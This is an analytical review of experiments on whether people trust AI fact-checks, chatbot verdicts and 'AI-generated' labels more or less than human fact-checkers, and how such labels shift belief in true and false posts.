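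Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal ran the two experiments in which AI fact-checking worked mostly for progressives. Their paper, forthcoming in *MIS Quarterly*, covers 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. According to the Leeds School of Business' *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), participants saw posts about subjects such as climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes. They rated how believable each post was and said whether they would discuss, comment on or share it.

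In the dissertation *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking* (2024), Shan reports that the advantage of AI checks over human checks among progressives grew when the person posting the news had a high reputation. Conservatives responded about equally to AI and human checks and relied more on the reputation of the news source.

Thatcher's explanation is that conservatives trust humans because they find them predictable and familiar, while progressives may trust the technology. The results fit the claim about progressives better than the one about conservatives, who did not follow human checkers more than AI.

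### Why the experiments disagree

The three studies differ in what they measured, when, and on which subjects:

| Study | Date | Subject of the false posts | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Published September 2023 | Accusations against a party | Credibility of the fact-check | AI and crowd labels reduced partisan bias |
| Jia and colleagues | From March 2021 | COVID-19 | Accuracy and believability of the post | Algorithm and fact-checkers about equal in both political groups |
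| Shan, Thatcher and Wattal | 2020 and 2022 news cycles | Climate, vaccines, immigration, taxes | Believability of the post and willingness to engage with it | AI ahead, mainly among progressives |

Chung and colleagues' result could differ from the others because they measured a different outcome. People may find an unwelcome correction fairer when it comes from AI and still believe the false post. But the choice of outcome can't explain why Jia's and Shan's teams got different results, since both asked people how believable the posts were.

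Whether algorithms or fact-checkers have more influence can depend on whether a study measures belief or sharing. When conservative participants in Jia and colleagues' study read false posts by conservative candidates, their average willingness to share them was 2.65 with no label, 2.43 with the algorithm's label and 2.21 with the fact-checkers' label. The fact-checkers' label therefore had slightly more effect on sharing, although the algorithm's had slightly more effect on belief among the same people. These differences were very small, but the one for sharing is in the same direction as Yaqub and colleagues' earlier result for Republicans.

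A steady change in attitudes to AI wouldn't produce this pattern, because the news in Shan's experiments came from both before and after Jia's data collection began.

The difference in topic is a more plausible explanation. Only the candidate's profile made Jia and colleagues' posts political, whereas people on the left and right already disagree about immigration and taxes. But both studies included health claims, and neither team seems to have varied the topic in a way that would isolate its effect.

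The two studies disagree only about liberals, since neither found a clear difference between software and fact-checkers among conservatives. Shan's sample was also small. If each participant saw one kind of check, the 370 people would divide into about 62 for each combination of check (AI, human or none) and political group, even with both countries combined. By the formula in the previous section, a comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations. The difference in AI's advantage between progressives and conservatives would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be detected as reliably. Small samples often exaggerate the effects they find, so AI's advantage among progressives may be much smaller than it appeared.

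Dividing people by party is a poor way to test the original argument anyway, because it is about distrust. Take the Pew figures, and suppose that software has an advantage of 0.26 standard deviations among people who think fact-checkers are biased, roughly what Horne found among people with low trust in news, and none among everyone else. The difference in its advantage between Republicans and Democrats would then be

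$$(0.70 - 0.29) \times 0.26 \approx 0.11$$

standard deviations. Neither Jia's nor Shan's experiments could reliably detect a difference that small, so both could have missed the effect even if the argument is right.

### A larger test among Republicans

Hegemann, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, tested labels from fact-checkers, AI and other users on 1,450 Republicans in September 2025. Participants scrolled through a simulated Facebook-like feed in which invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading and five true. A random quarter of the misleading posts had no label, and the rest carried one of the three. Hegemann recorded whether participants liked, shared or commented on each post.

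Excluding 241 people who never engaged with anything, participants engaged with 57.5% of the unlabelled misleading posts. AI labels lowered engagement by 2.3 percentage points and labels from other users lowered it by 2.1. Fact-checkers' labels lowered it by 1.0, which was not statistically significant. The 1.3-point difference between AI and fact-checkers' labels remained significant when Hegemann included the 241 people and when she weighted the sample to resemble Republicans nationally, but the difference between other users' and fact-checkers' labels did not.

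Hegemann had predicted that AI would do worse than fact-checkers, partly because Yaqub and colleagues had found that an AI warning increased Republicans' intention to share. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (2025), she notes that many people have since started using generative AI in everyday life, and suggests that Republicans may see it as less biased. The two studies also used different material. Half of Yaqub's labelled headlines were satire, while Hegemann's posts were political statements by the leader of the participants' own party.

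This is the best evidence that Republicans respond more to software than to human fact-checkers, but the effect is tiny. For every 1,000 misleading posts, the AI label would prevent about 13 more engagements than the fact-checkers' label. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of belief, because some of the comments may have been critical. The sample included no Democrats, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label worked better because Republicans distrust fact-checkers or would work better among everyone.

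### When people know which AI it is

All the labels so far came from software without a name or an owner. On X, people ask for fact-checks from particular chatbots, such as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, or Perplexity, from an AI search company. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1,671,841 such requests made in English between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

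For a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so 64% is a fairer standard for the bots than 100%. By that standard Grok fell 9.5 points short and Perplexity 6.3. (Versions of Grok that software developers can access directly did about as well as the humans.)

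Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6% one called a claim true and the other called it false. A Republican who asks Grok and a Democrat who asks Perplexity about the same post may therefore get opposite answers roughly one time in seven.

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 US participants. The chatbots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

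An AI source can therefore acquire a political identity, but not simply by having a name. Grok's may come partly from Musk, a prominent ally of Trump who has complained that other AI systems are "woke", and partly from its answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports that, on average, liberals approved of AI models' default answers more than conservatives did for every model tested except Grok.

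People can also learn to see a chatbot as partisan within minutes. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party (Nancy Pelosi for Republicans, Trump for Democrats).

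Without a warning, the conversation lowered agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it lowered agreement by only 0.86 points, or 28% less (95% confidence interval 16 to 40). The effect was similar in both parties. A milder note, which mentioned bias in general and said that AI companies try to correct it, reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness less. People who had read the strongest warning also wrote and argued more, so they seem to have actively resisted ChatGPT rather than ignored it.

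The warning left most of ChatGPT's influence intact, however, and another experiment found that a chatbot's politics barely mattered. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans chatbots instructed to reflect either left-wing or right-wing views. Participants saw examples of the news outlets each chatbot used, such as *The Guardian* or Fox News. When a chatbot correctly called a headline false, trust in the headline fell by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference based on how far the chatbot's politics seemed from the participant's own. This perceived distance mattered a little for true headlines that were politically uncomfortable for the participant.

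Those chatbots gave reasons and linked to at least three sources, often including a fact-checking site, so participants could rely on more than the chatbot's reputation. Nobody told them that the chatbot was biased against their party.

Politics had a much clearer effect on which chatbot people consulted. When He and colleagues let participants choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. An AI's partisan reputation may therefore limit who asks it for a verdict more than who accepts its answer.

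### Unnamed tools and company detectors

The results for unnamed software are the most relevant to a notice that "an AI detection tool" flagged the Tyson picture. They suggest that such software has at most a small advantage over fact-checkers among people who think fact-checkers are biased. This advantage should matter mainly for pictures that someone has a political reason to believe. Few people have such a reason to believe a fake photograph of a storm, but a viewer who likes the idea of Tyson holding a Palestinian flag may find the label "AI-generated" unwelcome, just as participants in Chung and colleagues' study did with corrections that helped the other party.

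The experiments by Renault's team and by DiGiuseppe and Robison are a better guide if the notice credits Grok or another well-known company's product, because viewers might judge the detector partly by what they think of its owner. A detector from a company with no clear political reputation would probably be more like Perplexity, and naming the company might change little. But these experiments tested chatbots that argued or explained, so the owner could matter more for a detector that gives only a verdict.

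Labels such as Meta's "AI info" fall between these cases. They don't name a detector, but users may assume that the platform made the judgment itself. According to surveys that Jia and colleagues cite, 90% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats believe that social media platforms intentionally censor political views. In Horne's experiment, warnings from the platform had no significant effect on people with little trust in news. A platform that runs its own detector may therefore lose the benefit of seeming neutral.

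Even an accurate detector could come to be seen as partisan. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds had in earlier work. If one party's supporters post more AI-made pictures during an election, a detector that makes no mistakes will flag their posts more often, and they may conclude that it is biased.

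## Whether readers take "AI-generated" to mean "false"

Horne's warnings marked posts as false, as did most of the labels in experiments on label source, but a detector label indicates only how an item was made. The fact-check results would apply directly to detectors only if viewers took "AI-generated" to mean "false". Many viewers seem to lean that way, but only slightly.

### Four combinations of origin and truth

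Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, collected social media posts, mostly from fact-checking sites, that made true or false claims with AI-made or human-made pictures. The table gives one of their examples for each of the four combinations. The last column shows what a reader would conclude by rejecting every claim with an AI-made picture and believing every claim with a human-made one.

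| Picture | Claim | Example | Reader's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | Hurricane Milton has flooded Disneyland | Rightly rejects it |
| AI-made | True | Rubbish fills the streets of Paris during a refuse collectors' strike | Wrongly rejects it |
| Human-made | False | Climate protesters have left Hyde Park covered in rubbish | Wrongly believes it |
| Human-made | True | Kim Jong Un rode a rollercoaster with a British diplomat | Rightly believes it |

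If all four combinations are equally common, this reader is right half the time. But real feeds probably aren't so balanced. Suppose that 100 posts include 10 false claims and 2 true ones with AI-made pictures, and 20 false claims and 68 true ones with human-made pictures. The reader's rule then gives the right answer for 78 posts, while believing everything gives the right answer for 70. So it can be reasonable to doubt a claim more after learning that AI made its picture. It is still a mistake to treat AI origin as proof that the claim is false, or a missing label as a sign that it is true.

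The effect of a detector label on belief therefore depends on two things: how far the viewer accepts the verdict about origin, and how much the viewer infers from it. Let *A* mean that AI made the picture and *E* that the event in it happened. If the label changes only the viewer's estimate of *A*, then

$$\text{fall in } P(E) = \text{rise in } P(A) \times \left[P(E \mid \text{human-made}) - P(E \mid \text{AI-made})\right]$$

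Suppose a viewer would be 80% sure that Tyson held the flag if the picture were a photograph, and 20% sure if AI had made it. A detector label raises the viewer's estimate that AI made it from 30% to 90%. The viewer's belief that Tyson held the flag then falls by 36 percentage points (0.6 × 0.6), from 62% to 26%. Another viewer might accept the label just as fully but think the event equally likely either way, perhaps after reading about it elsewhere. That viewer's belief wouldn't fall.

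### How labels change belief in each combination

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested all four combinations in a preregistered survey of 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Each participant saw 24 posts, six for each combination, and answered a yes-or-no question about each claim, such as whether Disneyland had flooded.

About a third of the participants saw no labels. Another third saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-made picture, and the rest saw labels that were sometimes wrong. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told both labelled groups that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated. The labels were therefore fairly similar to a detector's, although the instructions didn't explain how the system worked.

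They considered several ways people might use the labels. The labels could prompt people to examine every claim more carefully, or only the claims with labelled pictures, and either would improve their answers. Alternatively, people could treat the label as a verdict on the claim itself, which would improve some answers and worsen others.

The results mostly fit the last possibility. Compared with people who saw no labels, participants in the labelled groups were

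- less likely to believe false claims with AI-made pictures, as the labels' supporters would hope
- less likely to believe true claims with AI-made pictures
- more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures
- about equally likely to believe true claims with human-made pictures.

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the benefit was small. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-made pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't.

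Overall, the labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Seo and colleagues measured this ability with d′, which averaged 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them (p = 0.046). Someone with no general leaning towards "true" or "false" would be right about 59% of the time with the first score and 58% with the second. The labels didn't change how confident participants were in their answers.

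These comparisons probably understate the effect of accurate labels, because they combine the accurately labelled group with one in which some AI-made pictures had no label and some human-made pictures did. People followed the wrong labels too, which would have offset part of the effect in every combination and may even have hidden a rise in belief in true claims with human-made pictures.

The true claims with AI-made pictures were also somewhat artificial. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough real examples, so they took AI-made pictures that had circulated with false captions and wrote true ones. For example, they paired a picture that had been posted as a rare pink dolphin in the Philippines with a statement about how many pink bottlenose dolphins people have spotted since 1962. Participants may reasonably have wondered why anyone would illustrate a true story with a fake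 photograph. News organisations currently rarely do so, so this kind of mistake is less common in real feeds than in the survey.

### What labels do to unlabelled posts

The greater belief in false claims with human-made pictures is arguably the more worrying result, because people have long put misleading captions on real photographs. Participants may have assumed that the platform would have labelled any false claim. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and made them less watchful for older kinds of deception.

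Fact-check labels can have a similar side effect, which Pennycook and colleagues called the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare it with their own results for AI labels, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 1. In Pennycook's first experiment, fact-check warnings lowered ratings of the labelled headlines by 0.032 and raised ratings of other headlines by 0.011, about a third as much. In the German experiment, AI labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09 and raised belief in unlabelled ones by 0.019. The side effect of AI labels was therefore smaller relative to their direct effect, but larger in absolute terms.

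In the German experiment, though, the side effect often led people to the right answer. The rise was clearest for authentic photographs (0.024), all of which showed real events. It was smaller (0.011) and not statistically significant for unlabelled AI-made pictures, although the experiment was too small to show that the two rises differed. Since the AI-made pictures came from fact-checks, a viewer who equated "AI-made" with "false" would have done very well. Höltervennhoff and colleagues included false claims with real photographs, where the same habit does harm.

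A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on about a third of deepfakes. If labels lower belief by 0.09 in that third and raise it by 0.019 in the rest, the average change per AI-made fake is

$$-0.09 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.019 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx -0.017$$

If each false post with a human-made picture also gains 0.019, one such post for every AI-made fake would cancel the benefit. The true side effect could plausibly be anywhere from a third of this size to one and a half times it, and nobody measured it in a real feed. Still, labels that cover only some AI-made fakes could increase belief in false posts overall.

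### What people understand by the words

When researchers ask people what labels mean, people can distinguish how content was made from whether it was meant to deceive. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe work by Epstein and colleagues in which participants correctly associated "AI generated" with AI-made content, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. If people understand this difference and still believe labelled posts less, they may be using the label as a shortcut for judging accuracy rather than misunderstanding it.

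Words that suggest deception may lower belief further. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues in which "AI-generated" lowered belief in misleading posts by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27, although the margins of error overlap. Pawelczyk and colleagues themselves found almost identical effects for "AI-generated" (0.27) and "Misleading" (0.28). But the text beneath their "Misleading" label also explained that AI had generated the media, so the similar effects don't show that people would respond the same way to "misleading" alone.

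Platforms could try to prevent this confusion by explaining the label. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, compared short and long AI labels among 105 people, mostly undergraduates. The longest label named the AI model and warned that the image might not accurately represent real events. Participants found it clearer and more trustworthy than the words "AI-generated" alone, but it did not significantly change how believable they found the images. They may have already read that warning into the shorter label, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

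The label can also make people more willing to believe something false. Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang had 433 people rate eight posts about food safety and disease, styled after those on the Chinese platform Weibo. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, AI labels lowered trust in true posts but raised it in false ones. Readers who equated "AI-made" with "false" would have trusted both kinds less. The label may have made people less sure of their first impressions, which would have moved all ratings towards the middle. Alternatively, some readers may have thought AI would be more objective about science than an anonymous user.

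People also judge whether content is AI-made when it has no label. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults read an article about protests in California with either an agency photograph or a closely matched AI-made picture. When neither picture had a caption, 47.2% of those who saw the photograph said AI had made it, as did 45.8% of those who saw the AI-made picture. The question didn't allow "unsure" as an answer, so many were probably guessing.

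In a study by Adena and colleagues, people who thought an article's picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the outlet's newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. The researchers conclude that believing a picture is AI-made reduces demand for the outlet. But they randomly assigned the pictures, not the beliefs, and asked about the picture only after people had decided whether to sign up, so some people may have suspected AI because they already disliked the article. On average, neither the AI-made picture nor its label changed sign-ups.

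### Doubting a message and being persuaded by it

An AI label can make people doubt an article's accuracy without changing their minds about its subject. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 people in Britain an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report. The sample came from randomly chosen addresses, so it represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most label experiments.

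The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy. It barely changed their support for basic income or their general concern about misinformation online.

Familiarity with AI seems to have reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in journalism. The results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation, but by only about 0.08 among those who had. The experiment ran in mid-2024, and about half of the participants who read the explanation said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the same label might have less effect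 now.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion more directly. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read an AI-written argument for it, and then rated their support again. The policies were relatively unfamiliar, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, so many participants were open to persuasion. One group read that an expert AI model had written the argument, another read that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no author.

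The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Arguments labelled as human-written raised support by 1.04 points more than those labelled as AI-generated, but the difference was not statistically significant. Almost 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, so the label's small effect wasn't due to people missing or rejecting it.

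These results are compatible because someone can doubt an article a little and still find its reasons convincing. Even if persuasion weakened in proportion to perceived accuracy, a drop as small as the one in Britain would reduce a 9.74-point shift by only about half a point, which Gallegos and colleagues couldn't have reliably detected.

They also found no significant effect on how accurate people thought the arguments were, which does conflict with the British result. The wording may explain part of the difference, since "expert AI model" is more flattering than "ChatGPT". Expectations may matter too. Readers of what looked like a BBC page probably assumed a journalist had written it until they reached the label, whereas 31% of the Americans who saw no label already thought AI had written the argument.

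AI labels may well affect belief in pictured events more than they affect political opinions. Readers can judge the case for paying student athletes for themselves, whoever wrote it. But the only reason the Tyson picture gives viewers to believe that he held the flag is that a camera supposedly recorded it, and an AI label removes that reason. The experiments with pictures generally fit this explanation, although they used different measures and samples.

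### Who issued the label

None of these experiments told some participants that a detector had applied the "AI-generated" label and others that a fact-checker, the platform or the creator had applied the same label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mentioned the platform's system to everyone who saw labels, and Pawelczyk and colleagues named no source. Gallegos and colleagues told participants that an AI or a human expert had written the message, so their experiment can't show whose verdict on a message people would follow.

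Comparing existing kinds of label wouldn't settle the question either. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* discusses AI-content labels, fact-check labels and community notes as responses to AI-made pictures. These differ in the claim being made as well as in who makes it, so an experiment comparing them could show which works best but not whether the source was the reason.

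The closest evidence comes from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who held five focus groups with a total of 18 people from the United States and the EU before running their survey. Participants discussed labels based on detectors, data stored in the file, and the creator's own disclosure. They doubted that detectors were reliable and worried that whoever trained one could influence what it flagged. One said, "AI assessing AI, it's probably not reliable." Half worried about the power that labelling would give to a platform or an authority. Participants disagreed about who should make and enforce the rules, with suggestions ranging from governments to creators.

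These are the opinions of a few people who had just been asked to think about problems with labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite a study by Shusas and Forte in which young adults largely trusted automated labelling, so the distrust of detectors may not be widespread.

Participants were even more sceptical of disclosure by creators, because people can easily lie about using AI. But this is mainly a reason to distrust a missing label. Creators usually have little to gain by falsely saying they used AI, and may have something to lose. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people were trusted less after disclosing that they had used AI, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. If a stake in the verdict makes a source less credible, as Susmann and Wegener found, an admission against the creator's interest should be especially believable. Viewers might therefore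 defer more to a creator's "made with AI" label than to a detector's, even if they consider creators less honest in general.

An experiment to test this reliably would need around 3,200 people per label, or fewer if each person judged many pictures. In Horne's study, the gap between the AI and fact-checker warnings was about a quarter of the fact-checker warning's total effect. If the same were true of labels that lower belief in a picture by 0.27 standard deviations, the experiment would have to detect a gap of about 0.07 standard deviations.

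### Which fact-check results carry over

Findings about whether people notice a source should apply to detectors, because they don't depend on what the source was asked to judge. Many of van Erkel and colleagues' participants couldn't recall who had published a fact-check. Similarly, Adena and colleagues found that a photographer's credit under the real photograph reduced the share of people who thought it was AI-made by only about four percentage points. A detector's name in small print may have just as little influence.

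Distrust of institutions probably carries over as well. The focus groups suspected platforms of using labels to promote their own agenda. They objected to whoever controls the label, so the objection should apply whether the label concerns truth or origin.

Fact-checkers' and detectors' labels affect belief in different ways. A fact-checker's "false" directly addresses whether Tyson held the flag, while a detector's verdict affects that belief only through what the viewer infers from the content being AI-generated. That inference depends partly on the viewer's opinion of AI, which complicates comparisons between software and human labellers. Someone who thinks AI is accurate may readily accept a detector's verdict but see little reason to doubt AI-made content.

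Suppose a detector's verdict moves an admirer of AI from 30% to 90% sure that AI made the picture, but the admirer thinks the event is only 20 percentage points less likely if AI made it. A sceptic moves only from 30% to 50%, but thinks the event is 60 points less likely if AI made the picture. Both lose 12 points of belief that Tyson held the flag, although the admirer deferred to the detector three times as much. Researchers who asked only whether the event happened would record the same change for both, so to measure deference to a detector they also have to ask whether people think AI made the picture.

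## Experiments on advice about whether content is AI-made

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, two economists in Osaka, Fu and Hanaki (2024), tested deference to advice about whether a person or AI wrote a text. They asked students to estimate how much of a news article a person had written, showed them an estimate from ChatGPT or another student, and let them answer again. For a revision published in February 2026, they added sessions in which university linguists gave the advice. Because students and advisers answered on the same scale, the experiment could measure weight of advice, which is how far a student moved towards the advice as a share of the gap between the student's first estimate and the adviser's.

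### Estimating how much of an article a person wrote

The 30 articles were in Japanese and 309 to 462 characters long. People wrote ten of them for the news site Wikinews. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, generated another ten, and the last ten began with human-written text and continued with text from GPT-2. Students rated each article from 0 (all AI) to 100 (all human), saw one piece of advice for ten seconds, and then rated the article again.

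Participants had an incentive to answer carefully because one of their 60 answers, picked at random, determined their bonus. A perfect answer earned 2,300 yen, an answer off by 20 points earned 120 yen less, and one off by 60 points earned 1,080 yen less.

In the main experiment, run in November 2023 and October 2024, 45 students received advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4), and another 42 received the first answer of a fellow student in the same session. The two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate. Measured as 100 minus the average error, ChatGPT scored 72.1 and the fellow students 71.9, while someone who answered 50 every time would score 60.3. Yet the average weight of advice was 0.592 for ChatGPT and 0.326 for fellow students. This gap is more than six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

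Students' own first answers scored about 71, roughly as well as the advice. Averaging two equally good estimates is usually more accurate than using either one, because some of the errors cancel out. If the errors were reasonably independent, a weight near 0.5 on the advice would have been sensible. By that standard, students gave ChatGPT only slightly too much weight and their peers much too little.

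Following ChatGPT more closely seems to have helped. Scores rose from 70.3 to 73.4 in the ChatGPT group and from 71.3 to 72.7 in the peer group. Fu and Hanaki attribute the larger gain mainly to the quality of ChatGPT's advice, but that advice was only 0.2 points better on average. In their regression, which adjusts for advice quality, the ChatGPT group still improved by 1.7 points more than the peer group. Students' greater willingness to follow ChatGPT's advice is a likelier reason, although the ChatGPT group also started a little lower and had more room to improve.

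The comparison is weakened because the two groups saw different numbers as well as different adviser names. Two sets of advice can be equally accurate on average but differ in how plausible each number looks next to a student's own. Students were still more likely to change their answers after advice from ChatGPT when the analysis adjusted for the distance between their first answer and the advice, so distance alone doesn't explain the result. Showing both groups the same numbers under different adviser names would have been a stronger test.

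The main experiment compared software with laypeople, as did Logg and colleagues' work on algorithm appreciation, so it is more relevant to crowd labels than to fact-checkers.

### Linguists against ChatGPT

The 2025 sessions come closer to the comparison with fact-checkers. Eleven linguists from three Japanese universities each judged at least five of the articles without searching online. Fu and Hanaki told 44 students that their advice came from professors, assistant professors or lecturers in linguistics. Another 42 students received ChatGPT's advice, and 47 received answers that students had given in the main experiment.

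The last column of the table shows the revised answer each average weight would produce for a student who first answers 20 and then sees advice of 80. With a weight of 0.592, for example, the student would move to 20 + (0.592 × 60), or about 56.

| Adviser | Sessions | Score of the advice | Weight of advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023 and 2024 | 72.1 | 0.592 | 56 |
| Students in the same session | 2023 and 2024 | 71.9 | 0.326 | 40 |
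| Linguists | 2025 | 69.2 | 0.551 | 53 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 72.2 | 0.505 | 50 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 71.6 | 0.322 | 39 |

Students deferred more to ChatGPT than to the linguists if one uses ChatGPT's earlier result, but less if one uses its 2025 result. The 2025 comparison is cleaner because the linguists' group and the 2025 ChatGPT group both said before the task whether they expected AI or humans to be more accurate. Earlier groups answered this question afterwards, and being asked first might have made students think harder about whom to believe. Students' experience of AI also changed between the main experiment and the later sessions.

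Differences between sessions may still have affected the comparison. The three added sessions took place on 16 June, 30 June and 8 October, and the ChatGPT group took part in October. If each adviser had its own session, anything unusual about the day or the students who signed up would look like an effect of the adviser.

The linguists' lead of 0.046 is also much less certain than Fu and Hanaki's reported p-value of 0.013 implies. Their test seems to treat every answer as independent, but each student gave up to 30 usable answers, and a student who follows advice in one round tends to follow it in others. Using the standard errors from their regressions, which allow for this, the lead is only about 0.9 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.15. In the example, the student would end up anywhere from 3 points less to 9 points more persuaded by the linguist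 than by ChatGPT. Detecting a true gap of 0.046 reliably would take about 420 students per adviser.

Both advisers clearly had more influence than other students. ChatGPT had more influence than the earlier students in 2025 by about four standard errors, even though the students' advice was nearly as accurate.

Fu and Hanaki had expected ChatGPT to beat the linguists. So would anyone who thinks that detecting AI text is a technical job for which people naturally prefer a machine. The results offer little support for that idea when the human alternative is an expert. Students gave the experts at least about as much weight, even though the experts' advice was the least accurate of all. (The linguists received no bonus for accuracy, so their score may understate what they could do.)

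Most answers fell between copying the advice and ignoring it. In 2025, students kept their answer in 19% of rounds with ChatGPT and 15% with the linguists. They copied the advice exactly in about 12% of rounds with either. The linguists' small lead therefore came from students responding to their advice slightly more often, rather than copying it more.

Students who expected AI to be more accurate than humans gave ChatGPT's advice about 0.2 more weight than other students did, as the positive machine heuristic would predict. Students who expected humans to be more accurate did not give the linguists' advice any such extra weight. Perhaps students who think AI outperforms ordinary people still value a professor's advice. How often students used ChatGPT in daily life made no clear difference.

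Familiarity doesn't easily explain the change over time either. Students' average use of ChatGPT rose from 1.2 days a week in November 2023 to 2.1 in October 2024 and 3.0 in October 2025, but the weight they gave its advice rose between the first two dates and then fell. Fu and Hanaki think differences between cohorts mainly explain the lower 2025 figure, but they can't rule out an effect of the earlier questionnaire. The fall from the main experiment's average to the 2025 average is only about 1.7 standard errors.

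### How far linguists and ChatGPT resemble fact-checkers and detectors

Many of these students used ChatGPT every week, and they may have followed its advice partly because it had been useful for other things. A detector they had never heard of wouldn't have that advantage, but it might seem more competent than a general chatbot because it was built for detection.

The instruction to GPT-4 was also ambiguous. GPT-4 had to rate how "real" each article was, from totally fake to totally real, without being told that "real" meant written by a person. It may instead have rated whether the reported events had happened. This could have made its advice less accurate, but it matters less for deference, because students believed the number they saw was ChatGPT's answer to the question they had been given.

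People could defer to linguists more or less than they would to fact-checkers. Linguistics sounds directly relevant to whether a passage reads as if a person wrote it, and academics at a student's own university have an authority that a fact-checking organisation may lack. Linguists also have no reputation for favouring a political party. But a fact-checker could trace a quotation or find the original report, while the linguists offered only a number.

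All the students in this experiment attended one university, and in the main sessions 77% were men and about half studied engineering. GPT-2's writing is also crude by current standards. Loth, Kappes and Pahl reported in *Can Humans Tell?* (April 2026) that 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish news text by six newer language models from human writing. People who find it harder to tell the two apart might rely more on an adviser, or they might stop believing that any adviser can tell.

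### What students would pay for help

A second experiment, reported in *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025), included text from a newer model. In January 2025, 158 students at two universities estimated the AI-written share of 22 articles. The AI-written text came from GPT-2 for about half of the students and from GPT-4o, a much more capable model released in 2024, for the rest.

Students could buy help before giving their final answer. Some could bid for a detector, which was GPT-4o instructed to estimate the AI-written share, and others for a chat with another student. They bid up to 500 yen before each half of the task. The computer then drew a random price for each round and offered help at that price to students who had bid at least that much. A bid of 200 yen would win help in about two rounds out of five, at an average price of about 100 yen. Because the bid didn't set the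 price, students had no reason to bid less than the help was worth to them.

| AI text from | Help on offer | First bid (yen) | Second bid (yen) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | AI detector | 202 | 213 | 76.3 |
| GPT-2 | Another student | 87 | 76 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o | AI detector | 207 | 244 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | Another student | 110 | 92 | 70.0 |

Students valued the detector about twice as much as another student's help, but it didn't improve their answers more than the student's help did. Neither kind of help was much use on GPT-4o's text. Someone who answered 50 every time would have scored 72.5, better than either group. Students also didn't bid significantly more for help when the text was harder.

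Before the second bid, students saw how much they had improved in rounds with and without help. The average bid for the detector still didn't fall, and students offered the detector were more likely to raise their bids than those offered a chat. Fu and Hanaki call this over-reliance on AI.

The students' bids measure how much they wanted to consult an adviser, which can differ from how far they would follow the advice. Chatting with a stranger for two minutes takes effort and can be awkward, so some students may have bid less for it without doubting the other person's judgment. The experiment also didn't offer an expert. The results suggest that people may turn to a detector more readily than to another layperson, which matters when they decide for themselves whether to check a post.

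### A dedicated detector for videos

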